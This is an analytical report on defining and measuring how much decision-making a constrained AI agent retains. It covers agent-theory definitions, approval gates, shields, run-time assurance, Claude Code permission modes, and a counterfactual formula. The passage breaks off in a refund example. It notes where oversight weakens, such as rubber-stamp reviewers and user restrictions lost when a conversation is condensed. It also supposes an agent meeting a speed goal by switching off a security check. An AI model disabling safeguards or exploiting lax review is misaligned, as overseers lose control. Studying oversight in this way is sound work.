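# Measuring How Much Autonomy a Constrained Agent Retains

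## What it means to constrain an agent, and what autonomy can refer to

In robotics and computer science, autonomy usually means a machine's ability to work without a person directing each step. Engineers apply the word to self-driving cars, drones, planetary rovers and, increasingly, software agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Almost all of these machines are restricted in some way. A self-driving car may drive itself only on certain roads and in certain weather. A software agent may lack the password to a database or need a person's approval before it spends money. An agent can therefore have the skill to do a whole job alone and still decide very little of what happens. How much it decides is hard to work out, partly because people use "autonomy" for several different properties.

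### Agents, actions and what stands between them and the world

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that leading AI companies still define the term differently. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's stresses language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Public bodies have added their own descriptions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes systems that sense their surroundings, act on them "with a degree of autonomy" and use tools when a goal requires it. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, refers to systems that can plan and take autonomous actions affecting the real world.

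Each of these definitions builds in some independence, which makes it awkward to use when measuring how much independence an agent has left. An older and wider definition works better. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition covers both a thermostat and a language model connected to a web browser, and leaves open how free either of them is.

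An action is something the agent does to its environment, such as fetching a web page, clicking a button or applying a brake. A choice precedes the action, and an effect follows it. "Choice" here means that the system's own processing selected one action where it might have selected another, and it implies nothing about consciousness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy in a similarly modest way, as a property of engineering and deployment. A consequential action has effects outside the agent that are important or hard to undo.

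A constraint layer is anything between an agent's choice and its effect that removes, replaces, delays or reviews the choice. A missing permission removes options. For example, an agent without write access to a database cannot change a record, even if it chooses to. A speed limiter replaces one choice with another. An approval gate delays an action until a person or program approves it. A monitoring program reviews the action and may block it.

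Engineers have their own names for many of these layers. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report on agents that lists several:

- least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access that its current task needs
- human-in-the-loop oversight, which includes approval gates for high-stakes or irreversible actions
- interruptibility, which means that people can stop an agent, or reverse what it did, through a mechanism it cannot tamper with.

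The same list of recommendations includes tamper-evident logs of what agents do. A log constrains an agent only if someone reads it and acts on it.

An overseer is any person, program or organisation with the power to approve, correct, stop or take over from an agent. The overseer is often the user, but not always. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot calls on a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

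The locus of decision is the person, rule or system that determines what happens in a given case. One way to find it is to ask who was pivotal, meaning who could have changed the outcome by choosing differently. Suppose a company's filter blocks every payment above a thousand dollars. The locus is the rule (and, indirectly, whoever wrote it) for a payment of two thousand dollars, and the agent for a payment of fifty. Several parties can be pivotal at once. When an agent proposes a payment and a manager approves it, either could have prevented the payment by choosing differently, so the decision belongs partly to each.

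### Three meanings of one word

Autonomous capability is what an agent could do without help if nothing restricted it. Researchers estimate this capability by giving the agent tasks and seeing how far it gets.

Permitted autonomy is what the agent's designer, operator or regulator authorises it to do without asking. It sits in policies, contracts and settings.

This report uses "retained autonomy" as a working term for the share of outcomes that would change if the agent chose differently, after every constraint has taken effect. Test scores and settings pages cannot show this share, because it depends on how the constraints work in practice.

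Several papers distinguish what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more alone than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a failure would have cost a great deal. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, which they call over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities can support. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, similarly distinguish autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*,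 use separate scales for capability and permission, comparing the agent to an employee who can do a task perfectly well but must still seek approval.

An agent can also retain less or more autonomy than its permissions suggest. It may be allowed to send code to a shared repository without asking anyone, but if the repository's protection rules reject the code, the agent's choice has no effect. Another agent may formally decide nothing alone because it has to ask every time, but if the reviewer approves every request, the agent's choices still determine the outcome.

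Common definitions tend to miss retained autonomy. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far an agent's designers meant it to operate without user involvement, which is close to permitted autonomy. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it by behaviour, so that an agent with low autonomy is one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. Pauses are easier to observe than designers' intentions, but counting them leaves out what happens during each one. An agent that pauses fifty times and gets a reflexive approval each time has low autonomy by the glossary's definition but retains a great deal of it.

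### A coding agent that must ask before it deploys

A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for a developer, can repair a fault, test the repair and deploy it (put the new version into live use). Its operator lets it edit and test freely but requires it to ask before deploying. The agent finishes a repair and asks for permission to deploy it.

At that moment its autonomous capability covers the whole job, including deployment, but its permitted autonomy covers only the steps before deployment. Its retained autonomy over the deployment depends on the engineer who receives the request, even if the agent's skill and the written rule stay the same. If she reads the code and would have refused a bad change, much of the decision is hers. If she has approved the last forty requests without opening them and would approve anything, the agent retains nearly all of the decision, because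 a very different change would have gone live just as easily. If the company has frozen releases for the week and she must refuse every request, the agent retains none of it.

Real products follow this pattern. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* explains that the company's coding tool still requires approval by default for deploying and deleting, even after a developer turns on automatic approval for less destructive operations. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation describes the modes available in its coding agent, Claude Code. How Claude Code handles a deployment request depends on the mode. Developers can also add their own rules to change these defaults.

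| Mode | When the agent tries to deploy to production | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code stops and asks the developer | A person |
| Auto | A second AI model, the classifier, checks the action; it blocks production deployments by default | A model, unless the developer has specifically approved that deployment |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt | A rule fixed in advance |
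| Bypass permissions | The action runs at once unless a rule forbids it | The agent, within any such rules |

The agent's capability is the same in every row. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode is now the default because a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. For developers who used to answer the prompts themselves, this changed who decides without changing the agent.

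Who decides whether an action goes ahead can also change during a session. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, and then Claude Code does not take the blocked action.

The form of a restriction also affects how reliably it holds. If a developer types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier will treat the sentence as a reason to block deployment. But it re-reads the sentence from the conversation at each check, and the sentence can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. The developer would then still believe that the agent lacked permission to deploy, but whether deployment was blocked would depend on the classifier's other rules. For anyone who needs a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every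 mode.

Approval also differs from containment. LangChain's *Approval modes*, the documentation for another coding agent, warns that its automatic mode is a rule of thumb for authorising actions and does not confine the agent. Containment limits what an action can affect once it runs, for instance by blocking network access. An agent with an automatic approver and an agent in a sealed environment may both work all day without an approval prompt, yet differ greatly in the outcomes they can bring about.

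### What a measurement has to state

A figure for "autonomy" means little unless the evaluator specifies which sense of the word it measures. Feng and colleagues observe that people who evaluate agents rely mainly on capability benchmarks, which score agents on standard sets of tasks. These scores don't reflect the restrictions an operator later imposes. A reader who confuses the senses of autonomy may take a high score as evidence that the deployed agent operates without restrictions, or an approval rule as evidence that people make the decisions. The second mistake is probably more dangerous, since it suggests a safeguard that may not be working.

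Anyone measuring autonomy also has to specify which party the agent is independent of. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) explains that some theorists treat autonomy as a relation between an agent and its environment or other agents, and the practical cases support this view. In auto mode, Claude Code depends less on the developer and more on a classifier. In the medical example, the specialised agent could consult the chatbot before every step without any human seeing the exchange. It would then be free of human involvement but under constant supervision by its user, the chatbot.

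Definitions of autonomy differ on which kind of independence counts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only when nobody holds an operative mandate over it. If an owner records goals for the agent and keeps the authority to revoke or override them, the agent is "delegated". The owner need not use that authority, so an agent that has run for months without hearing from its owner would still count as delegated. Feng and colleagues would put the same agent near the top of their scale if its designers had intended it to run that way. Both descriptions are accurate because the first concerns power that somebody could use, while the second concerns how much human involvement the design calls for.

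Retained autonomy is a share of some set of decisions, so a measure of it also has to specify which decisions are included. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation, while even a thermostat seems autonomous if its job is narrow enough. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised in the background. They call this high autonomy with low agency, where agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In terms of retained autonomy, the agent has almost complete control over its calculations and none over anything else.

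The choice of what to count can reverse a result. Suppose the coding agent makes two hundred choices in an afternoon and stops to ask about only one, the deployment. It made 99.5 per cent of its choices alone, but if the deployment was the only consequential action, it took no consequential action alone. Actions of a similar kind can also differ in how much they matter. Zheng and colleagues note that a team can usually reverse a change to stored source code, but not a command to an industrial chemical process.

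It is also unclear where one decision ends and the next begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, a developer approves a plan and the agent then makes perhaps dozens of edits. This could count as one human decision or as dozens of machine decisions within limits set by a human. An agent that can only make recommendations may still influence a decision by determining which options its overseer considers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from freedom to proceed with it independently.

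### Two questions

Permissions and test scores are evidence of who really makes a decision when an agent is constrained, but we also need to know what would have happened if the agent, the overseer or the author of a rule had chosen differently. That is difficult to observe directly because each case happens only once.

An autonomy rating is a level or score that describes how independently a system operates, but published ratings may not show where the decision is made. Engineers have written such scales for cars, drones and software agents, and some laws and company policies attach consequences to them. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, which at the time associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk. Because that judgement is about capability, it would apply equally to two deployments of the same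 model, even if an engineer reads every change in one and approves every change without reading it in the other.

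## How agent theory defines autonomy

In the 1990s, researchers who built software agents tried to explain how these differed from ordinary programs, and most of their answers involved autonomy. Their definitions differ on which constraints reduce autonomy. For example, an agent that obeys every order is still autonomous under one definition, while under another an agent may lack autonomy even if nobody ever interrupts it.

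### Acting alone and acting for oneself

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave one of the best-known definitions of autonomy in 1995, which Franklin and Graesser quote in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996). They require an autonomous agent to work "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and to have some control over what it does and over its internal state. In 2026, Lassiter and Bent still described autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance.

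This part of the definition rules out only "direct" intervention, so it covers people who interrupt an agent but not restrictions they set up beforehand. When the coding agent asks to deploy its repair, the engineer who answers intervenes directly, so the agent isn't autonomous at that step. If the company had instead withdrawn the agent's deployment password a month earlier, nobody would intervene while the agent worked. The agent would then meet this part of the definition throughout, although it could no longer deploy anything.

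Requiring control over actions and internal state does not fill this gap, because the requirement is easy to meet. According to *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Wooldridge and Jennings accepted that even a thermostat qualifies. The same paper objects that a strict reading would exclude people, who do not fully control their internal states or everything they do. It proposes assessing autonomy for one part of an agent's behaviour at a time instead of for the whole agent.

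Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that senses an environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", with its actions affecting what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat does qualify. The agenda can be the agent's "own" even if a designer built it in.

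Franklin and Graesser test the idea on an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. The agent consults George and then obeys, and since both acts serve its single drive, they conclude that it acts autonomously. They admit that the agent is on the fuzzy boundary of their notion and seems quite useless. The example also shows that their definition is poorly suited to measuring constraint, because an agent that asks before every step and an agent that never asks would both count as autonomous.

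In Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on knowledge its designer built in instead of its own experience. Luck and d'Inverno report in *Autonomy* that the roboticist Luc Steels similarly considered a machine merely automatic if it cannot form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. A coding agent that learns from failed tests which repairs work would become more autonomous in this sense, even if an engineer had to approve each repair. Both definitions concern where an agent's competence comes from, which is separate from how much the agent decides.

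### Autonomy from whom, and for what

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that all such definitions are incomplete. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) treats autonomy as a relation, so calling an agent autonomous makes sense only if we say what it is autonomous from. The fullest statement is in slides for a later talk, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011), which add a goal and a context: X is autonomous from Y, for goal G, in context C.

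The coding agent shows why each part is needed. In a test environment, it may be autonomous from the developer for the goal of repairing a fault. It isn't autonomous from the developer for the goal of deploying the repair, and it may not be for repairing anything on the live system. For all of these goals, it may depend on the company that runs the servers. Someone who says only that "the agent is autonomous" could mean any of these relations.

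An agent can be autonomous from its environment or from other agents. It has some autonomy from its environment if its response to a stimulus depends on its internal state and on the outcomes it anticipates. Autonomy from other agents is harder to secure, because they can try to change what the agent believes or wants. Castelfranchi's 1995 paper describes a "double filter" against such influence. The first filter accepts beliefs only if they are relevant and credible. Promises and threats cannot change what the agent believes. For example, a bribe may persuade an inspector to say that a bridge is safe, but it gives her no reason to believe it. The second filter accepts another agent's goal only if adopting it serves a goal the agent already has. An agent that must accept any instruction from its operator lacks the second filter.

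Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy, which is freedom in how an agent carries out a goal, including the choice of means, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of its own. He regards motivational autonomy as the complete form, and an agent can have a great deal of executive autonomy without it. Most of the constraints in the previous section, such as approval gates and missing permissions, limit executive autonomy.

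In their "strong" view of autonomy, Luck and d'Inverno define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals, and they allow no degrees. The goals come from motivations, which are more basic and don't describe any particular state of affairs. In their example, greed is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. They need this starting point to avoid an infinite regress, because if every agent took its goals from another, no goal could ever have arisen. They also recognise a "weak" view, in which autonomy means independence from others and comes in degrees, and they consider it a useful approximation in practice.

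The difficulty with the strong view is that somebody has to supply the motivations too. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe an artificial agent whose hunger grows when it goes without food and falls when it eats. On the strong view, this agent is autonomous, but it wouldn't be if its designer had built in the goal "find food every six hours" instead of hunger, even though it might behave in almost the same way. Hunger makes the agent more flexible, since a motivation can lead to different goals in different circumstances, but it is hard to see why that flexibility should determine whether the agent has any autonomy at all.

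Castelfranchi's list of where goals come from suggests a less sharp division. Evolution or a designer may fix some goals, and an agent may learn others or adopt them from somebody else. It may also discover goals by reasoning that it needs one thing to get another. An agent that cannot choose its final goal can still produce many intermediate goals that nobody gave it.

### Dependence, delegation and discretion

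If autonomy is a relation, its opposite is dependence. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, hold that an agent is either autonomous from others with respect to a goal and a resource that it needs, or dependent on them. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) gives the theory a semi-formal statement. An agent has the power to do a task when it has both the ability and the resources. Agent *i* then depends on agent *j* for a task, in a given context and at a given time, when

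*i* lacks the power to do the task, and *j* has the power that *i* lacks.

This dependence exists whether or not either agent knows about it, so the paper calls it objective dependence. Agents may be wrong about their dependence. For example, an agent that holds a valid deployment password without knowing it may keep asking an engineer to deploy. In the paper's view, an agent doesn't really have a power it is unaware of, so this agent could gain autonomy simply by finding out that it has the password. This matters when estimating an agent's independence from how often it asks for help, because the agent may change its behaviour as soon as it learns what it can already do.

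An agent's autonomy also depends on how many parties it needs, and on whether it needs all of them or any one. If any one of three engineers can approve a deployment, the agent has what the paper calls an OR-dependence on them. If the security team and the release manager must both approve, it has an AND-dependence, and either can stop it. Adding a reviewer can therefore loosen the constraint in the first case and tighten it in the second.

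A weakness of dependence theory is that it groups together two different needs. An agent that doesn't know how to write a database query depends on somebody who does, and an agent that can write the query but lacks access to the database also depends on somebody. Under Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction, the first agent lacks self-sufficiency and the second lacks self-directedness. A better model might solve the first problem, but only a change in permissions solves the second.

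When a developer delegates a repair to an agent, she in turn depends on it to achieve her goal. She may specify every step or only the result, and the agent's discretion is whatever she leaves for it to decide. Castelfranchi and Falcone list discretion and "autonomy in delegation" as separate forms of autonomy. They add that joining an organisation can increase an agent's autonomy as well as reduce it, because the organisation supplies powers and resources. A coding agent that joins a company's system accepts its rules but also gets servers and data without which it could do very little.

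### Barber and Martin's share of the decision

Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, computer scientists at the University of Texas, wanted a measure of autonomy that a program could use. Their paper *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (2002) starts from three ways others can intervene in an agent's work: changing its environment, influencing its beliefs, or taking part in deciding which goals and subgoals it pursues. Barber and Martin treat freedom from the last of these as the primary dimension of autonomy. They define an agent's degree of autonomy for a given goal as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent.

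Their 1999 proposal turns this into a number. As Luck and colleagues summarise it, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, and one that takes no part in the decision has none. When several agents decide together, each one's autonomy falls in proportion to how many are involved. If *n* agents decide as equals how to pursue goal *G*, the simplest formula that fits this description is

*A*(*G*) = 1/*n*

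for each of them, and *A*(*G*) = 0 for any agent outside the group. An agent that plans a delivery route alone scores 1. If it plans the route jointly with three others, it scores 0.25, and if it merely drives a route that the others have chosen, it scores 0.

The score applies to one goal at a time. In Barber and Martin's example, a thermostat has full autonomy in keeping a room within a temperature range and none in choosing the temperature. In their view, people who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous are really disagreeing about which of these goals matters more.

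The score does not show whether an agent also makes decisions for others. In slides for the same work, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) give a score of 1, at one end of the scale, to both an agent that plans only for itself and a "master" that gives orders to others. They record the difference separately, by listing who makes the decisions, for which goals, and which agents must carry them out. Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, let agents change these arrangements while they work. For example, an agent that has lost contact with its commander can eventually stop waiting for orders and take the initiative. In at least one system they tested, no single arrangement worked best in every situation, and agents that could adapt did better overall than agents with a fixed arrangement. A score from the start of a task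 may be wrong by the end if the arrangement changes along the way.

The measure has two larger problems when applied to constrained agents. First, it doesn't count changes to the agent's environment, and a missing password is most naturally treated as such a change. The agent still decides alone how to pursue its goal, so it scores 1, however few options it has left. Second, the formula counts decision-makers but ignores how much each one contributes. If an agent and an engineer must agree on each deployment, they score 0.5 each, even if the engineer approves everything without reading it. The agent would then retain almost all of its autonomy, and the formula would understate it by nearly half.

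A more recent measure for supply chains, proposed in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), uses observed behaviour instead of a head count. It combines two quantities, each scaled from 0 to 1: how far the agent generates its own tasks, and how far it completes them without consulting outside decision-makers. The quantities can be weighted to suit different settings. The first is close to motivational autonomy and the second to executive autonomy, so combining them loses Castelfranchi's distinction. If the score were an unweighted average, an agent that invents all its tasks but always asks before acting would score the same as one that invents none and never asks.

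### An agent that chooses every step but not the goal

Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of keeping its website's loading time below two seconds. The agent chooses every step, and nobody reviews or blocks any of them. But it cannot refuse or replace the goal.

| Definition | Is the agent autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Yes | Nobody intervenes while it works, and it controls its actions |
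| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | A goal that someone else built in still counts as its own agenda |
| Russell and Norvig | It depends | The test is whether it learns from experience |
| Castelfranchi | In part | It has executive autonomy but no motivational autonomy |
| Luck and d'Inverno, strong view | No | It did not generate the goal |
| Barber and Martin | Yes for the steps, no for the goal | It scores 1 for deciding how to reduce loading time and 0 for deciding whether to |
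| Bradshaw and colleagues | In part | It directs its own steps but not its purpose; its self-sufficiency depends on its skill |
| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | It depends | The test is whether the company can still revoke the goal |

The last row can change even if the agent doesn't. If the company set the goal at the start but kept no authority over how the agent pursues it, the agent is autonomous rather than delegated, even though the company still owns it. Likewise, if one agent builds another and then gives up all authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step.

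The agent retains almost complete control over how to make the site faster, but none over whether speed is the right aim. The company's choice of goal is not the only important decision. The agent could meet a harmless-looking goal by compressing some images, renting a hundred new servers or switching off a slow security check, so executive autonomy alone can be enough to cause serious harm. The lack of motivational autonomy creates a different danger, because the agent must keep pursuing the goal after it has become a bad one, unless somebody intervenes.

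### Norms that an agent has adopted

The agent in this example had no choice about its goal. Castelfranchi distinguishes a goal that somebody writes into an agent from an order or norm that the agent adopts. To adopt a norm, the agent must be able to violate it and have some motive for following it. The motive may be selfish, cooperative or, more rarely, altruistic.

Two agents can comply with a norm against deleting customer records in different ways. One tries to delete them, but a filter stops it. The other could delete them but doesn't, because it has adopted the norm. The filter is plainly a constraint, but theorists can disagree about whether the adopted norm is one too.

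A constraint that an agent accepts can be seen as no longer a constraint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Immanuel Kant's idea of moral autonomy, in which a person gives the law to herself instead of obeying the commands of others. On this view, following a rule that one accepts is an exercise of autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno similarly allow autonomous agents to adopt other agents' goals to further their own ends, and Castelfranchi points out that being self-motivated doesn't mean being selfish.

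The other answer is that the constraint has only moved inside the agent. Luck and d'Inverno say that nobody can control a strongly autonomous agent from outside, by definition, but that a designer can give it motivations that constrain and guide it from within, so that control is "on-board". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also counts an agent's own commitments among its constraints, even when the agent is fully autonomous. Castelfranchi's account of adoption also supports this answer. An agent that adopts someone's goal holds it because it believes the other party has that goal, and only for as long as the other party does. If whoever wrote the norm can change the agent's behaviour by changing the norm, they still have some control over the agent.

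Both answers can be right because they concern different parties. An adopted norm affects which action the agent chooses, whereas a constraint layer acts between the choice and its effect. If the agent chose to delete the records, they would be deleted, so the agent is still pivotal and has lost no retained autonomy. The norm's author may also be pivotal, if a different norm would have led the agent to choose differently. The author can therefore gain influence over the outcome without reducing the agent's.

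The filter protects the records as long as it works, even if the agent wants to delete them. The adopted norm protects them without a filter, but only while the agent continues to accept it. If no records disappear, an observer cannot tell whether the filter or the norm is responsible. An evaluator could find out by giving the agent a copy of the records without the filter and seeing whether it deletes them.

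## How each kind of constraint moves the decision

Every constraint layer can take decisions away from the agent, but the layers differ in who makes those decisions instead, and when. If a filter stops an agent from deleting customer records, the person who wrote the filter made that decision, perhaps months earlier and without knowing which records the agent would try to delete. A manager who refuses the same deletion makes the decision on the spot.

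| Constraint | What goes in | What comes out | Who settles the matter, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced set of options | Everything the agent could do | A shorter list | The list's author, in advance; the agent then chooses from what remains |
| Filter | A proposed action | The same action, a substitute or nothing | The agent, if the action passes; otherwise the filter's author, in advance |
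| Data-flow rule | A proposed action and the origin of the data behind it | The action, a block or a request for approval | The rule's author, in advance, although the result depends on what the agent has read |
| Approval gate | A proposed action | The action or a refusal | The agent and a reviewer, just before the action runs |
| Power to interrupt | Actions already under way | The same actions, unless somebody stops them | The agent, until an overseer steps in |
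| Stopping to ask | A choice the agent is unsure about | A question | The agent settles whether to ask, and a person settles the answer |

### Removing options in advance

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. An operator can shrink any of these sets. A sandbox, a sealed environment for running software, removes actions that would affect anything outside it. A permission list names the tools or accounts an agent may use, and a geofence keeps a drone or vehicle inside a boundary on a map. An automated car's operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself, has a similar effect.

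The list can also change from step to step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a "shield" to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Before each step, the shield lists the actions that are safe at that point, and the agent picks one.

In one example, an agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to learn how to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield forces the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. Between these limits, the agent can usually choose whether to open or close the valve.

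An algorithm derived the number 93 from the engineers' safety rules and their rough description of how the tank behaves. It treats the tank as an opponent in a game and removes any action after which the tank's worst possible behaviour could break a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield removes no more than this requires, but the proof takes the engineers' description as given. If the engineers had assumed a faster inflow to be cautious, the shield would have removed the option earlier, so whoever describes the environment also makes part of the decision.

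### Replacing actions as they happen

A shield can also come after the agent. The agent proposes an action, and the shield passes it on if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe one. The agent needs no information about the shield. In the basic version, the substitute is fixed in advance, so the agent has no influence over it. Alshiekh and colleagues also propose a version in which the agent ranks its actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Both versions rule out the same actions, but the ranked version leaves more of the decision with the agent, which may get its second-ranked action instead of an arbitrary substitute.

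How and when an agent is shielded can affect how well it performs. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents trained with a restricted list of actions to agents given a correcting shield only after training. In some of its tests, the agents trained under the restriction did better, perhaps because they had learned to work within it.

Engineers who build aircraft and other safety-critical machines call a similar arrangement run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that sends a "desired" input to an assurance mechanism, which then outputs an "actual" input. The two are identical unless the desired input would be unsafe, in which case the mechanism changes it, ideally as little as possible.

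The primary controller may be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. At about the time of the third order, the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The engineers, rather than either pilot, made that decision when they specified in advance what the system should do if the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

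The Simplex architecture, a common form of run-time assurance, pairs a high-performance but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). The backup takes over when the machine approaches an unsafe state. Control returns to the main controller once the machine has recovered (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 uses a related scheme in which a second controller, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

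The designer must have the backup take over while it can still keep the machine safe, because waiting for a violation would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. How early the backup must take over depends on what it can do. With better brakes, it could wait longer, and the main controller would keep more of the decisions even though its permissions hadn't changed.

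*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation in place of an advance proof that the backup is safe in every situation. Engineers can then use backups that are hard to verify beforehand, such as neural networks. The designers still set the rule for switching.

### Rules about data, gates and interruptions

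A data-flow rule depends on where information came from as well as on the action the agent attempts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software labels each piece of data with its permitted readers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another. If the agent combines the two, only Ben and Cara may receive the result. If the agent then tries to send it to Ann, the software blocks the message or asks a person to approve it. The rule's author settled this in advance, but the rule applied because the agent had chosen to combine the documents.

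At an approval gate, a person reviews the particular case. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that can read files without asking but needs the user's approval for other kinds of tool call. The gate gives the user a chance to change the outcome, whether or not they use it well. The gate's designer also makes part of the decision by choosing which actions reach the user.

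Fixed rules and gates differ mainly in when the decision is made. A fixed rule moves the decision from run time to when the rule is written. Its author decides many cases at once without seeing any of them, and changing one threshold may alter thousands of outcomes. A gate keeps the decision at run time and gives it to a reviewer, who can consider details that a rule's author couldn't have foreseen but has to spend time on every case.

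An approval gate blocks an action until someone approves it, whereas a stop button lets the action go ahead unless someone presses it. An overseer with a stop button can decide the outcome only of actions she can notice and stop in time, and the agent decides the rest. The F-16 instructor had noticed the dive and had the authority to order a recovery, but he could not stop the dive himself.

Finally, an agent may stop and ask when nothing forces it to. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that can choose between asking the user once to trust a document and asking for approval of later actions one by one. To the user, such a question may look just like an approval gate, but the agent could have gone ahead without asking, so it still controls who decides.

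### Retained autonomy as a probability

Retained autonomy can now have a formal definition. For a given case, let *a* be the agent's proposal, *a′* a different proposal that it could have made, and *Y*(*a*) the final outcome after every constraint has acted on *a*. The agent's retained autonomy in that case is

*p* = Pr[ *Y*(*a*) ≠ *Y*(*a′*) ],

the probability that the outcome changes when the proposal changes and everything else stays the same. Over many cases, where case *c* has probability *p*(*c*) and a weight *w*(*c*) for how much is at stake, the total is

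*R* = Σ *w*(*c*) *p*(*c*) / Σ *w*(*c*).

If every case has the same weight, *R* is simply the expected share of cases in which the agent is pivotal.

The definition resembles one that economists use for political power. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, compare the actual outcome of a decision with a "shadow outcome", which is what would have happened if a given participant had acted differently. Averaging that difference over many possible situations gives the participant's power before anyone knows which situation will arise. Their measure also includes the size of the change, so it may be more useful for refunds of varying amounts than *p*, which treats a one-dollar change and a thousand-dollar change alike.

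The result depends on which alternative proposals the evaluator considers. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, of which five are safe, and a shield replaces every unsafe action with the same safe one. There are 45 ways to pick two different proposals from the ten. In 15 of these pairs, both proposals lead to the same outcome, because each is either unsafe or the substitute itself. The agent's retained autonomy is therefore 30/45, or about 67 per cent. If the evaluator had compared only the five safe actions, the figure would have been 100 per cent, and the shield would have seemed to leave the agent's autonomy intact. The alternatives should come from what the agent could do without restrictions, because otherwise an agent with two permitted actions could score as high as one with two thousand.

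The condition "everything else stays the same" is also a limitation. The definition covers only one changed proposal, with the reviewer behaving as she normally does. If the agent started making strange proposals every day, she would probably read them more carefully, and *p* would fall.

If an agent chooses to ask a question when it could have acted, it retains as much autonomy as if nobody had been available to ask, because acting might well have changed the outcome. But if a gate forces it to ask, acting alone is no longer one of its effective options.

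### A hundred refunds

Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests for a shop and proposes to pay or refuse each one. Its answer takes effect immediately in the 60 smallest cases. A fixed rule settles another 25, whatever the agent proposes. The 15 largest go to a reviewer, who imposes her own answer in 40 per cent of them and accepts the agent's in the rest.

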